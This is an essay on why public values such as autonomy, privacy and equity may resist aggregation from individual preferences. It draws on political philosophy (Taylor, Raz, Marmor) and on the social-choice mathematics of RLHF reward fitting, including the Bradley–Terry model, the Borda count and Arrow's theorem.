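# Why public values such as autonomy, privacy and equity resist aggregation from individual preferences

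## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Public values are standards that a community holds its institutions and rules to, such as equal rights, privacy or the rule of law. Political philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can arrive at such standards by asking people individually what they want and combining the answers. The question is now a practical one because AI developers do something similar. They collect many people's judgements of a system's outputs, combine them into a single score, and train the system to raise it. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that such a procedure will miss some or all public values even when it is carried out well.

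Suppose a town sets up an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about permits, services and benefits. To train it, the town shows a few thousand residents two possible answers to a question and asks them to mark the better one. The assistant learns to produce the kind of answer they favour. The town also expects the assistant, like any clerk, to treat the districts evenly, keep confidences, and leave private decisions to the people they concern.

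The ratings have no obvious place for those expectations to appear. For example, a resident in the northern district reports a broken streetlight and gets a full answer, with a phone number and a repair date. A resident in the southern district reports the same problem and gets a polite paragraph with neither. Whoever rates the southern answer compares it with a slightly worse polite paragraph and picks it, without seeing what the northern resident received. The unevenness exists only across the two exchanges, or more realistically across ten thousand, and nobody rated those together.

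Confidences are a little different because the expectation that the assistant will keep them can get into the data as a preference of some raters. If a man asks whether the family next door has applied for rent relief, the answer that tells him is more useful to him, and the family has no part in the rating. Some raters will still mark that answer down because they think a town office should not talk about people like this, but the weight of the expectation then depends on how many raters happen to think of it. Private decisions raise a different problem. If a woman of eighty asks about help with living alone, most raters may prefer the answer that urges her to move into a care home, and they may even be right about what would be best for her. But the town expected the assistant to treat the choice as hers, and there is no obvious way to include that expectation in a count of what other people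 would choose for her.

### Preferences, scores and rules for combining them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, which the person either states or shows by choosing. A utility function assigns numbers to the options so that the preferred option always gets the higher number. In the simplest case, only the order of the numbers matters, so 2 and 1 represent the same preference as 200 and 1.

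An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, choice or score. Different rules can give different results from the same opinions. If two residents give answer A five stars and answer B four, and a third gives A one star and B five, a majority prefers A but B has the higher average. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules and of which conditions they can meet together. One condition most theorists start from is the Pareto principle, which requires the collective ranking to put one option above another if everyone prefers it. If every resident would rather have the library open in the evening than in the morning, a town ranking that puts the morning first violates this principle.

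In machine learning, a reward function gives each output of an AI system a number, which training pushes the system to raise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the model on it. Training changes the model's policy, the rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explicitly links RLHF to social choice. Developers who pool the labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors into one reward model optimise an implicit aggregation rule, and have no grounds for calling the result society's preferences. Recruiting a more representative group would not settle which rule to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review for statisticians, leaves open whether the method should aim for average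 preferences, the preferences of particular subgroups, Pareto-efficient compromises or an objective with built-in fairness constraints.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. They judged that 82% of the papers used preferences as a proxy for values and that 79% never defined values. They drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of which are about training on human preferences or feedback, so it is not very surprising that a high share relied on preferences. They also report that most papers look for values in individuals rather than collectives, but their annotators agreed on that item only about 61% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

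In philosophy, welfarism is the view that how good a state of affairs is depends only on how well off each individual is in it. If the town's assistant leaks a confidence and nobody ends up worse off, a welfarist has to say that the leak made nothing worse. Value individualism is the looser view that whatever is good is good because of what it does for individuals. A value individualist can still object to the leak by counting respect as something one does for a person, whether or not it adds to her wellbeing.

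### Public values, and a survey that both sides can use

"Public value" is a less settled term than any of these. Rutgers (2015), in *As Good as It Gets?*, cites a count of 397 publications on public values, of which only 87 defined them. Scholars of public administration often use Barry Bozeman's definition, in which a society's public values are those that provide "normative consensus" on which rights, benefits and prerogatives citizens should and should not have; what citizens owe to society, the state and one another; and which principles governments and policies should rest on.

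Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, builds on this definition to argue that AI policy should start from values a society already shares. Nelson reports Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, in which more than 90% backed free speech and religious freedom, physical liberty and safety, gender equality, and equal civil rights for all. More than 80% backed privacy, economic opportunity, health care and protection for the interests of minorities. Privacy is listed by name, but autonomy and equity are covered only in part, autonomy through the various liberties and equity through civil rights, gender equality and minority interests.

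These large majorities help an opponent of the argument, because a survey counts individual answers. Calling a value public once enough people endorse it is itself an aggregation rule with a threshold. *Exploring the Public Values Universe* quotes Bozeman describing values in general as "complex personal judgments", which supports the opponent even more. Rutgers had already noticed that although Bozeman sets out to oppose economic individualism, he seems to give public values an individualistic basis by making consensus the test.

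Rutgers would leave consensus out of the definition of a public value. He points out that if everyone values having a television or a nice kitchen, that is still a private value, though many people share it. A value is public when people put it forward as serving the general interest. The definition at the head of this section likewise leaves out consensus and treats a public value as a standard for institutions and rules, as distinct from what a member wants for himself or herself. The number of members who endorse the standard is evidence that the community holds it. The opponent can still reply that the survey shows individuals hold these values, so someone can ask individuals about them.

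People also agree less than the percentages suggest. Bozeman (2019), in *Public values*, apparently reporting the same survey, found that people widely agreed on a handful of values but responded inconsistently when they had to apply them in short decision stories. *Is Health Care a Public Value*, which also draws on a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, found beliefs about health care incongruent enough to call for a theory of "public values dissonance". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people define even truthfulness, a value that seems widely shared, in conflicting ways. Nelson grants that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but that people disagree about what is fair in practice, so he wants citizens to deliberate as well as answer polls. Bozeman and Fukumoto (2019), in *Public Values Theory*, list identifying public values as one of three problems in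 their field's theory.

A developer cannot derive a rule for the assistant from a figure like 80%. But a critic who says that the ratings don't capture the town's standard of privacy needs to explain what that standard is, and the residents may not agree on one.

### Autonomy, privacy and equity

Autonomy, privacy and equity each have an individual sense and an institutional one. "Institutional" here refers to a standard, not the body that upholds it. *The Political Economy of Public Values* makes the same distinction for the public sphere, treating open deliberation as the public value and the place where people deliberate as an institution that enables it.

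For an individual, autonomy means running one's own life by one's own reasons. In the institutional sense, it is a rule that certain decisions belong to the person they concern, whatever others would prefer for her. The woman of eighty may dislike making decisions and wish that someone else would make them, but under the rule it is still her choice whether to hand them over.

Individual privacy is a person's control over what others learn about him, and people want very different amounts of it. Institutional privacy is a standard for how information may move, say from the benefits office to the assistant and on to a neighbour, and it covers residents who would not mind. (Engineers also speak of privacy when they mean protecting the raters' own data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does in discussing leaks through trained models. That is a real problem, but a separate one.)

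For an individual, equity means fair treatment in their own case. As an institutional standard, it concerns how a rule treats different people or groups relative to one another, so nobody can tell from a single case whether it holds. *The Political Economy of Public Values* defines a closely related value, "progressive opportunity", as the social conditions that give members an equal ability to use their talents and reach their goals. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) shows what the institutional standard requires of a training method. The method limits how far a reward model's predicted preferences may differ between groups, which requires a label for group membership in addition to the comparisons. To use this method, the town would have to record each resident's district and decide beforehand that districts matter.

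### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that public values resist aggregation may be making a claim about existence, about form or about data.

The claim about existence is that some values belong to groups or institutions and to no member alone. The philosophers Charles Taylor and Joseph Raz have written on goods of roughly this kind. According to Rutgers, if public values come from values that individuals hold, one can probably trace them and add them up, with some mechanism for resolving conflicts, but if they originate in a culture, identifying them takes politics and argument.

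The claim about form is that a reward function built from individual comparisons cannot express certain values, even with perfect data. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes a related but more cautious claim. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, as utilitarianism does, so it probably fits moral theories that do the same more easily than others. He describes rights as claims by individuals against collectives. Rights resist aggregation, and he thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that a system guided mainly by optimisation will respect them.

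The most modest claim, about data, is that the comparisons developers ask people to make do not contain the information needed to account for public values.

Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose first that only the claim about existence holds. The rule of even treatment belongs to the town and not to any resident, but the residents know it, much as people know the grammar of a language they did not invent. The town shows them the assistant's complete records for a year, two at a time, and asks in which one the assistant followed the rule better. Their answers contain the information about the rule, and a reward function that scores whole records can rank those that show even treatment higher.

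The claim about form applies even if every value is some individual's own. Suppose one resident prefers convenient answers to plain ones but will accept no risk of a leaked confidence, however small, for the sake of convenience. She compares different versions of the assistant and never contradicts herself, so the data are perfect, but a reward function still cannot express her view. If the function scores a plain answer 0, a convenient answer 1 and a leak −1,000, a version that leaks once in 2,000 answers and is otherwise convenient averages about 0.5, which beats a version that only gives plain answers. If a leak scores −1,000,000 instead, a version that leaks once in two million answers also averages about 0.5. Under any finite penalty, the function will favor convenience when the risk of a leak is small enough, whereas she would always refuse the risk. A defender of RLHF can fairly reply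 that her view is unreasonable, since almost anything a town office does carries some tiny risk, but that is an objection to her value and does not show that the function can express it.

The claim about data can hold even if all value is individual and a reward function can express all of it. Suppose the town asks each resident only which answer serves him better. A man who is curious about his neighbours picks the informative answer, and the family next door, who never see the exchange, have no say. In this case the town could fix the problem by asking the family as well, or by asking everyone which rule the assistant should follow when people ask about their neighbours.

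These claims call for different remedies. Better questions address the claim about data but not the claim about form, which calls for something other than a single score, such as a constraint that a higher score cannot override. If the claim about existence is true, ratings may still be good evidence of the town's standards, but they are not what makes those standards the town's. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar position on alignment in general, treating human preferences as relevant evidence and not as the final standard.

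One can also reject aggregated preferences without relying on any of the three claims. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that the deeper problem is the preferences themselves, which often drive societies into dysfunction even when they are coherent and locally legitimate. If this is right, an aggregation method that lost no information about preferences would make matters worse.

Proponents of some version of the argument include Smart and colleagues, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, who propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems be aligned with negotiated standards for their social roles. Welfarists in economics and philosophy reject the argument, and so, in effect, do researchers who try to learn a society's values from preferences. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*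 (2026) models each person's value system as a weighted sum and calls the framework "welfarist utilitarian".

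## Goods that belong to a group and not to its members one by one

A town has many things that no resident could have alone, but most of them do not support the claim about existence. A dam that keeps the river out of 4,000 houses, for example, protects either everyone downstream or no one, and protecting one household does not reduce the protection of the next. Economists call something with these two features a public good, which is different from a public value despite the similar name. Kallhoff (2014), in *Why Societies Need Public Goods*, notes that public goods have a reputation as troublemakers because they lead to market failures. In the case of the dam, the market can fail because each household can wait for its neighbours to pay.

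Suppose the dam costs 1.2 million dollars and is worth 500 dollars to each household. No household would build it alone, but together they gain 2 million, so the town should build it. In general, if the dam is worth v₁ to the first household, v₂ to the second and so on, it is worth building when v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ is greater than the cost. The true amounts may be hard to find out, since a household that expects a bill in proportion to its answer has a reason to give a low one. But aggregation suits this case well, because the dam's value to the town is just the sum of its values to the households.

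Joint supply is not enough to make a good belong to a group. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. Collective goods take concerted action to produce. Public goods are those that many people can enjoy without leaving less for others. Common goods, such as solidarity or a shared culture, are those that people can enjoy only with others. A dam is both collective and public, but a resident whose neighbours had all moved away would still benefit from it. Only common goods give much support to the claim that some goods belong to a group and not to its members one by one.

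### Taylor's argument

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made the best-known case for such goods in a 1990 essay, "Irreducibly Social Goods". He was attacking welfarism, particularly its assumption that any social good breaks down into goods for individuals. Taylor agrees that many do. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, reconstructs the argument and gives fresh air and national defence as Taylor's examples of "decomposable" goods. Defence requires a lot of pooled money and may inspire pride and even self-sacrifice, but it is good because of what it does for each person it protects.

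Taylor then turns to acts that have a meaning. A promise is possible only where people have a practice of making and keeping promises, whereas thunder happens however people interpret it. Taylor's model is language, and he borrows Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between *parole*, a particular act of speech, and *langue*, the system of words and grammar that the speaker draws on. A language survives only because people keep speaking it, but it is not just the collection of everything they have said, because each sentence depended on an existing language for its meaning.

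Many acts in a town, such as keeping a confidence, depend on an understanding that people share. If a woman tells a clerk about her debts in confidence, and he says nothing because he has forgotten her or is afraid of her brother, her secret is safe, but he has not kept a confidence. He can keep one only if they both know what a confidence is, and neither of them invented the idea.

A welfarist can accept all this and still treat the practice of keeping confidences as an instrument, like a dam. Taylor thinks this is a confusion, because one cannot separate these goods from the culture in which they occur and then look for another means to them, as he argues in passages of the essay quoted in Rothfork's *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*. The town could keep its houses dry without a dam by moving uphill, but it has no alternative to the practice if it wants confidences to be kept. So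 if the experiences are worth having, Taylor says, the cultures that make them possible are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

Some goods consist partly in a common understanding that people share them. In his essay "Cross-Purposes", Taylor describes a remark about the fine weather over the garden fence. Both neighbours already knew about the weather, and each could see that the other knew. Once one of them mentions it, they are attending to it together, and it becomes a matter "for us" and no longer just for me and for you. Friendship is like this on a larger scale. Two people who each privately valued the other's company, but didn't know the feeling was mutual, would not yet be friends. Sadian (2009) says in *Arguing from Identity* that such goods would not be what they are if people did not share them. Taylor extends the point to politics, where he counts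 taking part in one's own rule as an essential part of human dignity. Citizens would not have that part in their own rule under a kindly despot, even if he happened to enact every policy they wanted.

Taylor's essay is more suggestive than exact. Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, a master's thesis that reads the essay closely, draws from it a definition of an irreducibly social good as a social good that cannot be described as an aggregate of individual goods. He finds that neither of Taylor's classes of example, cultural goods and common goods, fits this definition. He proposes instead that a good is irreducibly social if it can be good for one person only by being good for others too. Friendship, love, parties and sporting contests fit this second definition. A race, for example, is dull for a runner whose rivals don't care about winning. But Vuille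 admits that the political stakes of Taylor's essay disappear under the new definition. That is a serious loss for anyone who wants to use the idea to defend public values such as the rule of law, which doesn't much resemble Vuille's examples.

Keba raises a different objection. Taylor values culture because it is a background condition of human choice, but culture has background conditions of its own. For example, different societies see death as a release, a defeat or an ordinary event, but they are all interpreting a biological fact that no culture made. If being a condition of choice makes something valuable, Keba sees no reason to value only culture.

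I think Taylor weakens Keba's objection to treating culture as special by distinguishing conditions that one could imagine a way around from those that are built into the thing itself. A neolithic village could not have built a pyramid because it had too few workers, but that is a fact about labour, not about what a pyramid is. A practice of confidentiality, unlike oxygen, is built into the act of confiding. But this distinction does not show that a community has a claim to public protection for its culture, which was the political conclusion Taylor wanted.

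### Options, parties and orchestras

Joseph Raz identifies similar goods by asking what personal autonomy requires. In *The Morality of Freedom* he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend his life there with enough to eat. The man can decide when to sleep and which ear to scratch, but nobody would call his life autonomous, because he has no options worth choosing between. Such options often depend on institutions; nobody can choose to become a surgeon, for example, in a society without a medical profession. In the chapter *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986), Raz concludes that autonomy requires collective goods, which he defines, more narrowly than Marmor, as public goods that are valuable in themselves.

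Raz's argument, however, rests entirely on the interests of individuals, and it even leaves room for adding them up. On his account, a group has a right when its members' shared interest in a public good is enough to put someone else under a duty, though no single member's interest would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the example of safe walkways in a city with dangerous traffic, a case much like the dam. One pedestrian's interest in walkways does not oblige the city to build them, but the interest of all its pedestrians together might.

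In *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), Jeremy Waldron considered the proposal that peace, a healthy environment and economic development are human rights. He doubted that individuals could have rights to communal goods, which, as Marmor quotes him, have worth to the members of a group "considered together, and not as individual recipients of benefit". His example is the conviviality of a party, which cannot be divided into shares for each guest.

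Denise Réaume calls a good participatory if one person's enjoyment of it depends on other people enjoying it too. Playing in an orchestra is a participatory good, but clean air is not, since each person can enjoy it whether or not others do. A violinist may have an individual right to join, but on Réaume's view only the orchestra can have a right to play as an orchestra. *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation* (Cross, 2024) describes something similar in a tradition of group singing, whose members value being part of a project that no single voice could carry out.

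Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, disputes Réaume's conclusion about rights, arguing that individuals can have rights to participatory goods. One could imagine a man with a right to make others speak his language with him. Most people would find that right appalling, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is because it would give him a claim over other people's lives that they themselves lack. The objection rests on a belief in equal standing, not on the structure of the good. The dispute does not affect the part of Réaume's account that matters here, which is that some goods exist only between people.

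### The individualist's case

A value individualist can accept that description and still deny that anything is good for a group. Marmor makes the point with Waldron's own example of a convivial party. The party is convivial, but its conviviality is good for the guests. Similarly, a society can be democratic or cultured, but this is good for its members, not for "the society" in the abstract. On this view, Waldron has confused the thing that has a property with the people who benefit from that property.

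Michael Hartney gave value individualism its name in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991). He holds that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, and that communities get their value from what they contribute to those lives. On this view, a practice may need a group to exist and still matter only for what it does for persons. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, adds a test. If something is an end in itself, one may not replace it merely because the replacement would bring about more good. For example, a town may replace a club with a better one, but it may not treat a resident that way. Haksar thinks only beings with their own consciousness can be ends in this sense, which rules out groups unless one regards them as unitary beings.

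The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended a more political individualism in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). For them, collective action is what individuals do when they decide to pursue their purposes together, and a constitution gets its authority from the agreement of the people who live under it. They reject the idea that the state is an organism with its own purposes, or that there is a public interest beyond the interests of those people.

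This goes further than Hartney, who is talking about what makes things valuable. Buchanan and Tullock also make individuals the judges of what is valuable. Someone could agree with Hartney that a practice of confidentiality matters only for what it does for residents and still think that many residents underrate it. So value individualism supports building a score from people's preferences only if we also assume that those preferences are a good guide to what is good for them, or that their consent is what counts.

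Individualists also have a neat way of representing the goods that Taylor and Réaume describe. Suppose three guests would each get 10 units of enjoyment from a party if the other two enjoyed it, and nothing otherwise. If one asks what each guest could get alone, the answers add up to 0. But nothing forces a welfarist to ask that. He can let each person's wellbeing depend on the whole state of affairs, x, and then add:

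W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + u₃(x)

Here u₁(x) is how well off the first guest is in situation x, which includes how the other guests are doing. When all three enjoy themselves, W is 30. The formula is still a sum over individuals, but each person's well-being can now depend on how the others are doing.

This reply is strong and covers most of the examples, but it does not quite settle the argument. At a second party, the guests might ignore one another and each take a pill that produces 10 units of enjoyment. The formula would again give 30. Taylor would say that this party lacks the good that made the first one worth having, and the welfarist would ask who is worse off. A value individualist who isn't a welfarist can side with Taylor, because he may think real company is good for a person whether or not it adds to her enjoyment. The disagreement is then about what is good for people, and neither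 side needs to suppose that the party itself has interests.

### Depending on individuals without being their sum

Miodrag Jovanović defends what he calls value collectivism, the view that a national, ethnic or religious group can have value independent of what it contributes to its members' wellbeing. Suppose the last speakers of a small language happily switch to a larger one, and nobody ever misses the old language. On Jovanović's view, something of value may still have been lost. Hartney would have to deny this. People's intuitions about such cases differ, and it is unclear what evidence could settle the disagreement.

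Most of what people want to say about groups does not depend on accepting value collectivism. Newman (2020), reviewing Jovanović, argues that one can justify irreducibly collective rights without adopting value collectivism in full, and that adopting it might weaken those rights in practice. Keba defends Taylor against the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argues that all goods are ultimately goods for individuals because only individuals have interests and concerns. Taylor never denied that goods are for individuals, only that one can understand some of them by studying each individual in isolation.

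One view between value collectivism and simple addition is that facts about a group depend entirely on facts about individuals but are not their sum. Suppose that two residents in the north of the town each wait 2 days for a streetlight repair and two in the south each wait 8. The next year, one resident in each district waits 2 days and the other waits 8. The list of waits is the same and the total is still 20 days, but the gap between the districts' average waits has fallen from 6 days to 0. That gap depends only on how long each resident waited and where he or she lives, but no one can work it out from the total alone.

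Philosophers say in such cases that group facts supervene on individual facts, meaning that the group facts cannot change unless something about the individuals or their relations changes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes views of this kind to Newman and to Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that an organised group can form attitudes, including judgments that most of its members reject, which one cannot reduce to the members' own. It also gives the homelier example of a football club that drops a player. The decision is in the club's interest, and as a member he shares that interest, though he would personally much rather play. One would not discover what is good for the club by adding up how much each player wants to be on the pitch. (A value individualist will add that the club's success matters only because players and supporters care about it, and the example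 gives no reason to deny this.)

In *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, Lyon (2022) argues for a middle position on social justice, in which individuals are the ultimate source of value but we can still evaluate groups or the relations between them. His main reason is that changes to a group can affect future people. When women in some societies changed what others expected of them at home and at work, they altered the choices open to people not yet born, whom nobody could have listed. A study that measured only the effects on individual members of the population would have missed much of this.

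A sceptic may be right that Lyon has found a limit on our knowledge, not on individualism, because a complete list of everyone who would ever live, and what happened to them, would leave nothing out. But nobody has such a list, and the town has to decide now how its assistant should treat the southern district. The people who will live there in thirty years are not among the raters.

Desmarais-Tremblay (2021) presents a middle position from economics, an account of "merit goods" in which a community's values grow out of a long history of dealings between individuals and don't require an organic community. People who accept those values may support public spending on something they would not choose for themselves. For example, a resident who never reads can vote to fund the library. If public values arise this way, individuals are their only source, but a survey of what each resident wants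 for himself or herself would not measure them correctly.

### Equity, autonomy and privacy

Of the three values, equity most clearly depends on more than one person. A town's only resident could have a good or bad streetlight, but not an equitable one. Marmor's distinction still applies, because an uneven service wrongs the residents who get less. Equity is a property of how the town treats many people, but it may matter only because of what it does for them. Deciding which groups to compare is harder. Lyon imagines a society in which people with surnames from A to M earn more than the rest by coincidence. That pattern depends on individuals in the same way as the gap between the districts, but few people would regard it as the same sort of injustice. The fact that a pattern supervenes on individuals therefore doesn't settle whether it matters.

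Autonomy is different because individuals have it, although it depends on social conditions. The woman of eighty who wants to go on living alone can enjoy her autonomy even if her neighbours do not enjoy theirs. But she can live at home with help only if someone runs a home-care service, as one would expect from Raz's argument, and her refusal to move settles the matter only if relatives and officials recognise that the decision is hers.

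Privacy belongs only partly to the group. If the town keeps a man's debts secret, the secrecy protects him whatever happens to other people's records, so in this respect it resembles clean air. But keeping a confidence, unlike merely not revealing a fact, needs the kind of shared practice that Taylor had in mind. Marmor, drawing on Raz, observes that everyone can enjoy the public atmosphere of a society that does not tolerate torture. Similarly, an office's reputation for discretion makes it easier to ask for help, even for residents who have little to hide. But that benefit is a public good in the economist's sense, and one can add it up across residents, as with the dam.

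### What follows for aggregation

Some goods therefore exist only between people, and some facts that matter are about how people stand in relation to one another. The stronger claim that such goods matter apart from anything they do for people remains unproven, and a critic of aggregation would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

Suppose that the bolder form is false and value individualism is true. Every public value would then depend on what happens to individuals, but it would not have to be a sum over them, so value individualism does not by itself vindicate RLHF. The claim about form may still stand, because the resident who will accept no risk of a leak cares only about what happens to persons, and a reward function cannot express her view. A value individualist also does not have to be a welfarist, although the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved that any view that gives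 weight to something besides wellbeing will conflict with the Pareto principle in some cases.

The formula that lets each person's wellbeing depend on the whole state of affairs gives the defender of aggregation a good answer to Taylor and Réaume. But it requires a number for each person in each complete state of the town, including everyone's repairs, secrets and decisions. The raters who train the town's assistant compare two answers to one question. To rely on the formula, the defender must explain how such comparisons could supply those numbers.

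## How many people's comparisons become one reward function

The town's developers have a few thousand records of which of two answers a resident preferred, and they have to use these to fit a reward function that also covers answers nobody has rated. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this step as a kind of election. If the residents want different things, the fitting works as a rule for aggregating their preferences. But developers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise, as if everyone were trying to measure the same quality and some people had made mistakes.

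### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer y has a hidden score r(y), and that a rater's chance of picking y over another answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

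The developers look for the scores that make the residents' actual choices most likely. For every comparison in which a rater preferred y to z, they count a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

and they adjust r until the total loss is as small as possible. The loss is close to zero if y already scores much higher than z, and it grows roughly in line with the gap if z scores higher. If there are only two answers and 60 of 100 raters prefer the first, the best fit gives it a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In practice, r is a neural network that computes a score from the text of the question and the answer, which is why it can also score answers that no resident has seen.

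The developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. To stop it from drifting too far from the base model, which is the model as it was before this stage, they subtract a penalty for the distance. They look for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π, base)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the training finds the best possible policy, that policy has a simple form:

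π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × e^(β × r(y))

So training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(β × r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time. With β = 10, it gives it 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer the other answer either keep their share or almost lose it, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with what anyone prefers. (Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the separate reward function and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, but in theory it arrives at the same policy.)

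### Arrow's theorem and the Borda count

Social choice theorists have known since 1951 that they cannot have everything they might want from an aggregation rule. In that year, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if there are three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule for producing a collective ranking meets all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
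- The rule satisfies the Pareto principle.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's preferences always decide the collective ranking.

Majority voting on each pair fails because it can produce cycles, a problem known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose three residents rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has no favourite. A reward function can't contain a cycle, because it gives every answer a number and numbers have an order. Fitting one to people's comparisons must therefore violate another of Arrow's conditions, and the standard method violates independence.

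It does so because it reproduces the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. An answer's Borda score, divided by the number of voters, is the sum of its win rates against the other answers.

The proof is short. Suppose that the developers know exactly what share of raters prefer each answer to each other answer, that comparisons cover all pairs equally, and that r can give each answer any score at all. When the total loss is at its minimum, a small change in the score of any one answer y cannot reduce it. Setting the slope of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

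average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's average win rate, if we count a comparison of y with itself as a tie. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. Then y's average win rate equals f(r(y)). Because f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, one answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate. Ernst Zermelo gave the equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the theorem for RLHF.

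Suppose A is a short answer to a question about permits, B is a long one, and C is B with a spelling mistake. Sixty per cent of the residents like short answers and rank the three answers A, B, C. The other 40% like long answers and rank them B, C, A. The win rates and fitted scores, with C's score set to zero, are as follows.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of win rates | Fitted score |
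|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted scores imply that B would beat A in 58% of comparisons, when in fact A wins 60% of them. Without C, the misspelt answer that nobody ranks first, the developers would have compared only A and B, and A would have received the higher reward.

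This result is defensible because everyone ranks B first or second, whereas 40% of the residents rank A last. The Borda count in effect treats the number of places between two answers as a sign of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. The 40% put B two places above A, while the 60% put A only one place above B. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives a weaker independence condition that allows the places in between to count, and the Borda count satisfies it. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours answers with broad support over polarising ones, though critics reply that it also favours bland ones.

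But C stands between B and A only because the developers happened to produce it. Language models generate many near-copies of the same answer, and Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding near-copies can change the fitted rewards by more than a small amount. Their remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

A routine step in preparing the data can also change the rule. Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward function. The fit then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and the order becomes A, B, C. The town would get short answers if its developers took this step and long answers if they didn't, though few people would think of it as choosing a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable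 Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the same point about machine learning in general, where the choice of a loss function is often an unacknowledged choice of aggregation rule.

### How strongly people prefer what they prefer

Suppose the assistant starts answering questions about buses with a picture of the timetable instead of a paragraph. Ninety residents find this slightly easier and gain 1 each. The other ten use screen readers that can't read the picture, and they lose 20 each. If each resident picks the answer that suits them better, the picture wins 90% of the comparisons, but its total effect is 90 − 200 = −110.

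Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of comparisons an option wins reflects some information about strength of preference, but it doesn't show whether people gain or lose overall. The model treats choices as partly random and people who care less as less consistent. If each resident chooses this way, the 90 who gain 1 pick the picture 73% of the time and the ten who lose 20 almost never do, so the picture wins 66% of comparisons instead of 90%. If the ten lose only 5 each, they still almost never pick the picture and it still wins 66%, but the residents now gain 40 in total instead of losing 110.

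Theorists call this a failure of identifiability. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that unless the function that turns differences in utility into choice probabilities is a straight line, two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in total utility, even when there are only two answers to compare. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the win rates are known exactly.

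An economist might object that the numbers 1 and 20 mean nothing, since nobody has a scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. If we doubled all the numbers in one woman's utility function, she would behave the same way, so we could not detect the change by watching her, but the policy with the highest total for everyone may change. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) respond to this problem by applying voting rules to whole policies, using the share of all possible policies that each person would rank below a given one. Under one of their rules, a tenth of the people can block a policy if all of them prefer slightly more than nine-tenths of the possible policies to it. The ten residents with screen readers might be able to block the pictures this way, without anyone measuring their loss. However, the method requires knowing how each person would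 rank whole policies, which is much more than the town's records contain.

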